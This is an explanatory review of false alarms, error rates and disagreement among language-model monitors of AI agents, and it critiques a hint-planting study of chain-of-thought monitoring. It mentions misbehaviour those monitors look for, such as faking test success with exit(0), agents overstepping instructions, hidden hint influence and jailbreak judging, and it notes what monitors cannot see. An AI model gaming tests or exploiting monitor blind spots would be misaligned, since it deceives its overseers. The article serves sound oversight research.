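# False alarms and model-dependent verdicts in language-model monitors

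## How a language-model monitor works and how its mistakes are counted

A language-model monitor is a language model that reads what another AI system wrote or did and judges whether that system misbehaved. Companies use monitors to check coding agents and chatbots that produce more output than staff could read. Researchers use them to measure how often models cheat or go along with harmful requests. A flag is a monitor's verdict that a case is misbehaviour. Many flags are for harmless work, and two monitors can reach opposite verdicts on the same transcript.

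A monitor can raise false alarms for several reasons, which need different remedies. It may be bad at telling good behaviour from bad. It may tell them apart well enough but flag behaviour on too little suspicion. Or it may apply a definition of misbehaviour that its users, or another monitor, do not share. The wrong flags look much the same in all these cases, so it helps to be exact about what goes into a monitor, what comes out, and what the error rates measure.

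### What goes in and what comes out

Much current work builds on a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for cheating in the output of a reasoning model, which writes out step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) before it answers. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that one sign of cheating was the command exit(0), which ends a program at once and reports success, so tests that never ran can count as passed. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same set-up as its baseline.

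The prompt can be very short. In AutoMonitor-Bench, a benchmark of 3,010 labelled cases, the monitor receives a task and a "student's" response, with the chain of thought if there is one, and must return a single field, true or false. In a longer version, the monitor must also give a category, a severity and exact quotations, and must report no misbehaviour if the evidence is insufficient. Neither version defines misbehaviour beyond giving "Safety Issue" and "Gaming" as sample categories, so each monitoring model has to rely on whatever notion of misbehaviour it learned in training.

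A monitor's verdicts also depend on what its designers leave out of its input. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks the actions of the company's coding agent before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands through which the agent acts on files and services. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into approving something. It also removes what the tools return, because that text can contain planted instructions. This leaves the monitor with less context. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, for example, the monitor's input doesn't show whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. Anthropic also tried a variant that saw only the tool calls, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

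Some monitors return a score instead of a yes or no. With AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta, a language model reads the original request and the steps the agent has taken, then judges whether the newest step serves an aim that did not come from the user. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, ran it on the open model Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the probability the model gave to the answer "true". They used the highest probability in each session as that session's suspicion score. A score becomes a flag only when it reaches a threshold, which someone has to choose.

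### Prompted models, guard models and cascades

The monitors described so far are general-purpose models with instructions. They are convenient because changing the definition of misbehaviour only means editing a paragraph of text. MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to schools, uses monitors of this kind. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of the company's evaluators, each a commercial model with a written rubric for a single kind of failure.

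A guard model, by contrast, is specially trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, made its Qwen3Guard series by further training its own general models on more than 1.19 million examples. The smallest version has 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards and makes it practical to run on heavy traffic. But part of a guard model's definition of harm comes from its training data, and users cannot edit that part. Qwen found that changing the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples was enough to flip the verdict on borderline cases.

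In a cascade, one monitor checks only what another has flagged. Anthropic's coding monitor is a cascade that uses the same model for both checks. The first check is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reads the same transcript again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, while the full cascade blocked 0.4%. However, on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with the full cascade. The 17% is a rough figure because it represents only about nine actions, but a rise is unsurprising because the second check can release actions the filter flagged but can't catch any it missed.

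### The four outcomes

A yes-or-no monitor can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose it reads 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain misbehaviour. It catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving | 90 (true alarms) | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Benign | 999 (false alarms) | 98,901 (correctly passed) | 99,900 |
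| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Three rates come out of this table, and each divides by a different total:

- **False alarm rate** (or false positive rate) = false alarms ÷ all benign cases = 999 ÷ 99,900 = 1%
- **Miss rate** (or false negative rate) = misses ÷ all misbehaving cases = 10 ÷ 100 = 10%
- **Precision** = true alarms ÷ all flags = 90 ÷ 1,089 ≈ 8%

This monitor does well on the first two rates, but only about one in twelve of its flags is actual misbehaviour, a precision of about 8%. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would leave about 100 false alarms and 90 true ones, raising precision to about 47%. Catching all 100 bad cases at the original 1% false alarm rate would raise it only to 9%.

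The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of all monitored cases that really are misbehaviour, which here is one in a thousand. Write b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate. The formula that Abbasi and colleagues use then reads:

precision = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

When misbehaviour is rare, precision exceeds one half only if the false alarm rate f is below roughly b(1 − m), which is 0.09% in the example. Overlooking this is usually called the *base-rate fallacy*. To guard against it, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misbehaviour, reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. That figure is an estimate of how often users send malicious requests, used because no good figure exists for how often models misbehave.

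A monitor's precision depends heavily on the base rate. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of rogue agents, reports that a language-model judge caught 95.4% of the rogue cases with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. At the test set's 8.1% base rate, this gives a precision of about 60%, which the paper counts as a success at realistic rates. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the same error rates would give a precision of less than 2%.

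Bad cases make up a much larger share of most test sets than that. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, between 16% and 86% of the test samples were attacks or anomalies. If half the test cases were bad, the monitor in the table above would have a precision of 99%.

They then calculated AlignmentCheck's precision, assuming that 2% of sessions were attacked. Running on Llama, it flagged 17.3% of the benign sessions in AgentDojo, a standard collection of agent tasks, which implies a precision of about 10%. With the same prompt and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8%, which implies a precision of about 32%. But on a second benchmark, AgentDrift, it raised more false alarms with Claude than with Llama, flagging 31.3% of benign sessions compared with 22.1%.

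A monitor's false alarm rate depends on the harmless cases it is tested on. Abbasi and colleagues show this with a simple statistical detector, not a language model, which flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are harder to tell from attacks. When attacks made up 2% of sessions, the detector's precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

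The unit of counting can also mislead. Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate is per action, so if errors were independent, a session with 100 checked actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. AlignmentCheck's standard rule flags a whole session when any single step looks bad, so each additional step adds to the chance of wrongly flagging the session.

### What false alarms cost

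When a monitor can block an agent's actions, a false alarm stops legitimate work, and the harm depends on how the system handles the refusal. In Anthropic's system, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and turns to the user. Anthropic concedes that even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if every false alarm ended the session.

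When a monitor works after the fact, its false alarms burden the people who read its flags. At MagicSchool, Rohlfs and colleagues had a second model re-examine about 140,000 failures that their evaluators had reported over six months, and it failed to confirm 94% of them. Disagreement between two models doesn't prove that the flags were wrong, but the team also checked flags from a synthetic benchmark of 2,482 cases and found 24 real failures among 4,002 flags, a precision of 0.6%. After they rewrote the rubrics, chose a judge model for each evaluator and required repeated runs to agree, 43 of 88 flags were real. These evaluators look for factual errors, bad teaching and risks to students, so the numbers don't apply to monitoring agents for cheating or sabotage, though the strain on reviewers is probably similar. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, the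 pass rate dropped from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to investigate to establish that nothing had gone wrong with the product.

People may also stop paying attention. The best evidence comes from permission prompts, which ask a person to approve each action of a coding agent, rather than from monitor flags. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests. Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more prompts. The low starting rate should be treated with some caution, because the testers were not working on their own code and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with its monitor. The decline within sessions is harder to attribute to these factors.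 However, people do not always habituate to warnings. Rohlfs and colleagues cite research on product warnings which found that warnings can make people more vigilant.

In research, false alarms can inflate published results. Studies of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, usually let an automatic judge decide whether an attack worked, so each false alarm counts as a success for the attacker. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against 6,642 human labels and found that their mistakes had raised the reported success rates of many attacks. Best-of-N was the most affected. It tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. A judge with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about ten of 10,000 harmless responses, and one is enough for the attack to be counted as a success. The paper proposes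 multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. Its main finding, that judges do little better than a coin flip, applies only to responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, because the human labellers saw no others. This selection removed most of the easy refusals, which a judge would have got right.

### Who decides what is benign

Calculating any of the rates above requires knowing which cases are benign, and the reference labels that supply this knowledge are hard to get. Yang, Wu and colleagues note that misbehaviour often appears only under particular conditions, so they provoked it with misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, where they could check whether the hint had changed the answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues used a similar method for part of AutoMonitor-Bench. For cases of gaming a task's rules, they required two annotators to agree, and they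 kept only tasks with a clear contrast between a good response and a bad one. This makes the counts unambiguous, but it excludes the borderline cases that reviewers of real transcripts would argue about. Yang, Hu and colleagues call the yes-or-no format a methodological choice that does not describe real-world monitoring.

A label can also cover fewer kinds of error than the monitor checks for. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges that check answers against source documents. The label recorded only whether an answer repeated one planted falsehood, but the judges could object to any error. Human reviewers examined 25 objections that the automatic labels counted as false alarms and found no real false alarms among them. In 22 cases the judge had caught a different, real error, in two the label was wrong, and one remained unclear. The reviewers drew these cases from a targeted sample, so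 the result may not hold for apparent false alarms in general.

Sometimes even careful people cannot settle on a label. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters sorted 240 model responses into safe, harmful and ambiguous, then reconciled their differences. They judged only 132 clearly safe or clearly harmful. The sample deliberately favoured responses on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the ambiguous share would be lower in ordinary traffic. However, those are also the responses where a firm answer would be most useful.

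Qwen allowed for this uncertainty by letting its guard model answer "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". Strict mode counts a controversial case as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. Qwen scored both modes on collections of user prompts with F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision with the share of unsafe cases caught. On the ToxicChat collection, the largest model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis collection, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The same model did better in a different mode on each collection because the two collections use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

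## What detection theory predicts about false alarms and disagreement

Switching Qwen's guard model from loose to strict mode makes it flag more text but does not make it better at telling safe text from unsafe. Signal detection theory separates how readily a detector flags something from how well it tells the two kinds of case apart. Engineers developed the theory in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists and doctors later applied it to yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses eye pressure as an example. High pressure suggests glaucoma, but some healthy eyes have higher pressure than some diseased ones, so any cut-off will misclassify some eyes.

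### Scores and thresholds

Detection theory treats a monitor as giving each transcript a suspicion score, whether or not anyone can see it. Misbehaving transcripts tend to score higher than benign ones, but the two ranges overlap, so lowering the threshold for flagging catches more misbehaviour but also causes more false alarms.

Suppose the scores of benign transcripts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For monitors A and B, the scores of transcripts that show misbehavior follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. For monitor C, the shift is only one standard deviation.

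| Monitor | Distance between curves | Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| C, stricter threshold | 1 | 1.5 | 7% | 69% |

A and B are equally good at telling misbehaviour from normal behaviour, even though they look like opposites, and moving A's threshold to 1.5 would turn it into B. C raises as many false alarms as A, but the same change of threshold would make it miss more than two-thirds of the misbehaviour, so its users need a better monitor.

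The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is known as d′ ("d-prime") and measures discrimination. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, which need only the miss rate m and the false alarm rate f:

d′ = z(1 − m) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(1 − m) + z(f)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For A, z(0.93) is about 1.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5. B also has a d′ of 2, but its c is +0.5. A negative c means the monitor flags readily.

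In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to five language models that checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations were correct and others broke one of the user's requirements. The models wrongly rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when no explanation was attached, and 60% when the researchers attached a detailed account of the checks behind each one. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, although the models still caught practically every error. Chen and colleagues conclude that the threshold had moved and discrimination had not changed.

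The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. When a model catches every error, the formula gives an infinite d′. The researchers therefore used a standard correction, which makes the result depend on the number of judgements. Only a test with harder errors could show whether discrimination held steady. The reviews in this part of the experiment did not name the restaurant, and this was the stated reason for about 60% of the false alarms. Adding the names cut false alarms sharply. A monitor that seems to flag too much may therefore lack information, and supplying that information may be better than adjusting the threshold.

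### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a monitor performs at every threshold, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of misbehaviour caught on the vertical axis. A and B are two points on the same curve, while C's curve runs below it.

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) shows how to draw an ROC curve from ratings. One reader rated 109 CT scans on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". If only the top rating counts as a flag, the reader caught 65% of the abnormal scans and flagged 3% of the normal ones. If the top two ratings count, the figures are 86% and 22%. Each step on the scale is a separate threshold that adds a point to the curve.

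The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. This interpretation holds whether or not the scores follow bell-shaped curves. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The reader of the scans had an area of 0.89. Monitors A and B would have 0.92, and C would have 0.76.

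Swets (1988), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Diagnostic Systems*, recommended ROC analysis because neither the threshold nor the base rate affects the result. But the area under the ROC curve also counts thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that flag half of all harmless work. Some researchers therefore use a partial area, which covers only part of the curve, usually the part with few false alarms. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors by partial area and found no significant difference between GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three could still flag very different numbers of transcripts if each set its own threshold.

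### How much two monitors must disagree

If one monitor flags a share p of a set of transcripts and another flags a share q, they must disagree on at least |p − q| of the transcripts. Let a be the share that only the first monitor flags, and b the share that only the second flags. Transcripts flagged by both add equally to p and q, so p − q = a − b. The monitors disagree on a + b of the transcripts, which is at least |a − b| and therefore at least |p − q|. For example, if one flags 30% and the other 10%, they disagree on at least 20%.

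Disagreement is at this minimum when one monitor flags everything the other flags, and more. That would happen if A and B gave every transcript the same score and differed only in threshold. They would then disagree only about transcripts scoring between 0.5 and 1.5, which make up 24% of benign transcripts and 24% of misbehaving ones.

Monitors with equal flag rates can still disagree. Two monitors that each flag 10% of transcripts may flag the same ones, or may flag entirely different ones and disagree on 20%. If two monitors each had A's false-alarm rate of 31% but made their errors independently, they would disagree on about 43% of benign transcripts (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found a similar effect in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses a language-model judge to compare chatbot answers. Changing the judge's design could change many individual verdicts while leaving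 the overall result almost the same.

Some of this disagreement is chance, because a model can change its verdict when it reads the same text twice. *Behind Aggregate Scores* therefore counts only disagreement beyond what identical reruns produce. It cites a measurement by Ayyagari in which rerunning four judges changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output.

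### Threshold, discrimination or definition

Two monitors may flag different transcripts because their thresholds differ, because one discriminates better, or because they apply different definitions of misbehaviour. The best way to begin separating these causes is to equalise the false alarm rates, by setting the thresholds so that both monitors flag the same share of the same benign transcripts, and then compare the monitors again.

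If the monitors differed only in their thresholds, setting them to the same false-alarm rate will make their miss rates match and remove most of the disagreement. If one monitor discriminates better, it will still miss less misbehaviour. For instance, with false alarms held at 7%, monitor A misses 31% of misbehaviour and monitor C misses 69%.

A difference in definition is harder to identify. If one monitor counts skipping a slow test as cheating and another does not, they will still disagree about skipped tests after their false alarm rates are made equal. The monitor whose definition differs from the one used for the reference labels will also seem to discriminate badly. Researchers can score both monitors against labels for each definition, or give both the same written definition and see whether they still disagree about skipped tests.

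A change of definition can also look like a change of threshold. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave four small models the same agent transcripts under a strict safety policy and under a lenient one that covered the same risks. The models each changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, and all but one of the changes went from unsafe to safe, as they would if the threshold for flagging had been raised. Rerunning an identical prompt changed at most 6.8% of verdicts, so random variation explains little of the difference.

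Giving a model a shared definition does not ensure that it will use it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that judges tend to rely on the notion of safety they learned in training. They followed the supplied rules better when the researchers disguised the task as sorting text into "category 1" and "category 2". In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Claude Haiku marked most responses in one category as unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. Other judges did not, although all the judges agreed more closely on violence. Raising Haiku's threshold would not resolve this disagreement, because it would also reduce Haiku's flags for violence.

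This makes it risky to infer a threshold from the error rates alone. Yang, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini raised many false alarms and missed little, while GPT-5-nano did the opposite. Yang, Hu and colleagues found a trade-off between the two kinds of error across 22 models. Different thresholds would produce both patterns, but so could broader and narrower definitions.

### Separating monitor, prompt and chance

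A larger experiment can measure how much of the variation comes from the monitor, the prompt and chance. In a crossed design, every monitor reads every transcript under every prompt, several times over. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets out a statistical model for such data. Leaving out the terms for temperature, it treats each verdict as a sum:

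verdict = average + transcript + prompt + monitor + (transcript × monitor) + (transcript × prompt) + (prompt × monitor) + remainder + run-to-run noise

The monitor term captures a monitor's general tendency to flag more or less than others, which may come from its threshold or from a broader definition. Messing recommends recalibrating or removing a monitor whose tendency is far from the others'. The transcript × monitor term captures disagreement about particular cases, which may come from discrimination or definition. When this term is large, Messing recommends reading the disputed cases.

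He applied the model to 141 chatbot responses from a safety benchmark, scored by three judge models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety score. Disagreement between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and the interaction between prompt wording and judge added 12.4%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. These percentages are shares of the uncertainty in an average score. Run-to-run noise matters much more for a single verdict, because averaging over many responses cancels most of it.

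Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, seems to contradict the finding on prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the only judge, changing the prompt moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. The results probably differ partly because this is the largest change among 12 prompts, while Messing's figure describes typical variation. An experiment with one judge also cannot separate a prompt's general effect from its effect on that judge, and in Messing's data most of the effect of wording was specific to the judge.

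The repeated runs are essential because a single run cannot separate noise from the most specific interaction in the statistical model, as Anand (2026) points out in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. Each repeat must also be newly generated. In Anand's experiment, the service that ran the models at first returned stored copies of earlier answers for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

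Too few repeats also make prompt wording look more important than it is, because chance differences between runs get counted as effects of wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this when studying judges that chose the better of two answers. For two of the judges, run-to-run variation made up 76% and 89% of all disagreement. Setting the temperature to zero removed almost all of this variation in a Qwen model, but the estimated effect of prompt wording rose nearly fivefold. A monitor that gives the same answer every time may therefore still depend heavily on the wording of its instructions.

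Running more transcripts through one monitor gives a more precise flag rate for that monitor but no information about what another would flag. Anand shows a similar limit when a single judge compares AI systems. Part of the error comes from how that judge treats particular systems, and adding test questions does not reduce it.

### Where the theory breaks down

Many monitors answer only yes or no, so they have no visible threshold to adjust, and each has one operating point per prompt, meaning one false-alarm rate and one miss rate. A monitor with fewer false alarms and fewer misses than another is better at that point. When one monitor has fewer false alarms but more misses, or the reverse, deciding which discriminates better requires an assumption about the shape of the score curves.

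The formula for d′ assumes that both curves have the same width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory in which the widths differ. Suppose that the scores of misbehaving transcripts are twice as spread out as those of benign ones, with the means still two units apart. The standard formula then gives a d′ of 1.25 with the threshold at 0.5 and 1.75 with the threshold at 1.5, so raising the threshold alone would make the monitor seem more skilled.

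Asking for graded answers can help, since each level of confidence acts as a threshold, but only if confidence tends to differ between right and wrong verdicts. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-Next-80B's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma 3 27B's confidence was more useful, averaging 75.6 for wrong rejections and 91.3 for correct acceptances.

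Errors can also cluster on certain topics, and a single false alarm rate doesn't show this. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of required points. Three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of its 85 errors. In Zhang's experiment, the choice of prompt moved the measured rate of harmful responses by 39.6 points for copyright and not at all for harassment.

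The false alarm rate then depends on the mix of harmless cases, as with the hard negatives in Abbasi and colleagues' test, so it can drift as the work changes. If a monitor flags 1% of ordinary coding sessions and 41% of legitimate security work, and security work makes up a tenth of benign sessions, the overall false alarm rate is 5%. If security work grows to three-tenths, the rate rises to 13% with the same monitor and threshold. Two monitors with equal overall rates can differ just as widely on a single topic, so equalising the rates within each topic is worthwhile when there are enough labelled cases.

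## Experiments that plant a misleading hint

Yang, Wu and colleagues planted misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, each pointing to a wrong answer. A model that switched to the hinted answer had probably been swayed by the hint. When a model kept its original answer but a monitor flagged it for following the hint, that was a false alarm. In their November 2025 paper, the researchers argue that monitors are badly over-sensitive. This is probably true, but the score behind the claim does not count false alarms, so several of the paper's finer comparisons fail.

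### Six models and eight hints

The researchers tested six open reasoning models with between 1.5 and 30 billion parameters, three from the DeepSeek-R1 family and three from Qwen3. The questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition; GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; and the moral questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. AIME answers are numbers, so the team added three plausible wrong options to each problem. They used eight kinds of hint:

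| Hint | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| User suggestion | A line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X |
| Tick mark | A mark beside the right option in each worked example, and beside a wrong option in the real question |
| Wrong few-shot | Worked examples that include the question itself, with a wrong answer |
| Biasing few-shot | Worked examples whose right answers all have the same letter |
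| Prefilled wrong answer | A wrong first answer in the model's own name, followed by a request to reason afresh |
| Metadata | A tag that gives X as the answer |
| Validation function | A few lines of Python that check whether the answer is X |
| Unauthorised access | A system message stating that the model has gained unauthorised access and that the answer is X |

Some hints were much stronger than others. On the moral questions, the unauthorised-access message swayed 66% of Qwen3-4B's answers and 82% of Qwen3-14B's.

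The main monitor was Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Its prompt listed signs of misbehaviour, including copying, relying on authority or metadata, gaming the evaluation, using leaked answer keys, and guessing first and inventing a justification later. It also invited the monitor to name any other misbehaviour it could support with quotations, and told it to report none if the evidence was insufficient. These instructions covered much more than whether the model switched to the hinted answer, so the monitor could flag some other behaviour in a model that had resisted the hint.

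The paper summarises the monitor's mistakes in two scores:

- **Over-sensitivity score** = share of all cases flagged × share of answers kept
- **Escape score** = share of all cases not flagged × share of answers switched to the hint

Averaged over the eight hints, the over-sensitivity score ranged from 31% for the smallest DeepSeek model to 59% for Qwen3-30B. The escape score ranged from 1.2% to 3.6%. The researchers concluded that the monitor rarely let misbehaviour through but often flagged models that had done nothing wrong. They also tried eight ways of shortening or lengthening Qwen3-4B's reasoning, and the over-sensitivity score stayed high throughout.

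The researchers also used these scores to contrast GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-nano. GPT-4o-mini had the highest over-sensitivity score and a low escape score, and they describe GPT-5-nano as the opposite.

### What the monitors objected to

The paper prints some of the monitors' explanations, which are the most direct evidence of what went wrong. In one case, the hint was a validation function that accepted only answer C. The monitored model worked through two moral scenarios, found nothing wrong in either and correctly answered D. The monitor, GPT-4o-mini, objected that D conflicted with "the implicit answer key in the provided validation function". It had mistaken the planted wrong answer for the correct one and faulted the model for not giving it.

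In another case, a metadata tag gave the answer as C. The model wrote that it was confused, that its own analysis pointed to B and that the metadata might be wrong. It stuck with B, but the monitor reported that the model had relied on the metadata.

A third model reconsidered its approach to a chemistry question several times before settling on an answer, and the monitor labelled this circular thinking. That verdict is more defensible than the researchers allow. The printed reasoning ends with "I think I'll go with option B", which sounds like a guess, and the monitor's prompt listed guessing followed by a made-up justification as misbehaviour.

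The paper also shows the opposite mistake, in which the monitor accepted a model's open reliance on a metadata tag as reasonable use of the information. The researchers suggest that monitors react to local wording, such as any mention of a hint, and fail to track what the model finally did. The metadata case fits this explanation well, but a few chosen examples can't show how common the problem is.

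Some later monitor prompts are meant to rule out these mistakes. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), the monitor chooses among four verdicts, one of which is that the model noted the hint but gave a different answer. Only the verdict that the hint meaningfully influenced the answer counts as a detection. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), which looks for errors in reasoning, is instructed not to flag speculation or self-questioning.

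Even with clear instructions, a hint that a model discusses and then dismisses is hard to judge. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) compared a GPT-5 monitor with a human annotator on 120 cases. They disagreed on 14, and in ten of those only the monitor reported influence. In most of the 14, the model had reasoned about the detail and then set it aside. All 120 cases came from runs in which the planted detail had shifted the model's behaviour, and a model can write that it is ignoring a detail and still be swayed by it. The monitor may therefore have been right about the influence even where the human was right about the text, so the disagreements do not necessarily show that the monitor was over-sensitive.

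The two teams' prompts would also label some transcripts differently. For multiple-choice questions, Duzan and Cooper Stickland's monitor has a separate verdict for cases where the model noticed the hint but did not use it. Their headline detection rate counts these cases as detections, while the four-verdict prompt counts them as negatives.

### A score that ignores where the flags fall

The larger problem with Yang, Wu and colleagues' results is that the over-sensitivity score doesn't depend on which cases the monitor flags. Suppose a monitor reads 100 cases and flags 40. The model kept its answer in 60 of the 100 and switched to the hinted answer in the other 40. The score is 0.40 × 0.60 = 24%, whether the monitor flagged all of the switched cases or none of them.

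| | All 40 flags on switched answers | All 40 flags on kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over-sensitivity score | 24% | 24% |
| Actual false alarms | 0 | 40 |
| Escape score | 24% | 24% |
| Actual misses | 0 | 40 |

A perfect monitor and one whose flags are all false alarms therefore get identical scores. Multiplying the two shares gives the right count only if the monitor flags kept and switched answers at the same rate, and so cannot distinguish them. The paper's appendix states that it treats flagging and switching as independent events, but a test of a monitor needs to measure whether flags depend on what the model did.

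The appendix also calls the over-sensitivity score a false positive rate, but its denominator includes all cases, not just the benign ones, so the score can never exceed the share of answers the model kept. A monitor that flagged every transcript would score 30% on a model that kept 30% of its answers and 70% on one that kept 70%.

The escape score has the same weakness. If only 20% of the answers had switched, a score of 2% would mean that the monitor missed 10% of the switched answers, though it could easily be read as a miss rate of 2%.

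Answers can also change to a third option, as when a model first answers A, sees a hint for C and then answers B. The appendix equates the share of answers kept with one minus the share switched to the hint, but neither share includes these cases. They are also hard to label, because the hint may have confused the model, or the model may have guessed differently the second time.

Labelling each case separately avoids most of these problems. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, call a response "motivated" if the model switches to the hinted answer, "resistant" if it keeps an answer other than the hinted one, and "aligned" if it would have given the hinted answer anyway. Switches to a third option were uncommon in their data. Yang, Wu and colleagues' formula counts both resistant and aligned cases as kept answers. Combining them matters for weak models, which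 will sometimes choose the hinted wrong answer even without the hint.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland counted false alarms case by case. They slipped an irrelevant detail into a request, for example that critics had attacked an airline's labour practices, and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. In the cases where it did not, the GPT-5 monitor still reported influence at these rates:

| Task | Detail mentioned in passing | Model told to act on the detail and hide it |
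|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice between two options | 3% | 39% |
| Rating essays, job candidates and the like | 28% | 47% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 9% | 25% |
| Writing code | 22% | Too few cases |

The researchers also tested the monitor on transcripts with no planted detail, while telling it that there was one. It reported influence in at most 3% of these. The monitor's false alarm rate therefore ranged from below 1% to 47%, depending on which harmless cases it read. The figures in the last column are high partly because a model that refuses a secret instruction usually discusses it in its reasoning, which the monitor's prompt counts as influence by design.

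Yang, Hu and colleagues likewise counted false alarms and misses case by case when they built AutoMonitor-Bench. Its lead author also led the hint experiment.

### What the data can still support

The paper does not report its overall flag rates, but readers can calculate them from its other figures. Besides the two monitor scores, it reports two scores based on how often a model openly relied on the hint, according to a separate judge. "Robustness" multiplies that share by the share of answers kept. "Scheming" multiplies the share that did not openly rely on the hint by the share switched to it. The four scores give four equations with four unknowns. Solving them for Qwen3-14B shows that the monitor flagged about 88% of all cases, and that the model kept 62% of its answers and switched to the hint in 19%.

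| Monitored model | Over-sensitivity score | Cases flagged | Answers kept | Switched to hint | Kept answers flagged, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 31% | 95% | 32% | 23% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 44% | 86% | 52% | 20% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 55% | 84% | 66% | 22% | 75% |
| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 87% | 56% | 25% | 77% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55% | 88% | 62% | 19% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59% | 85% | 69% | 17% | 79% |

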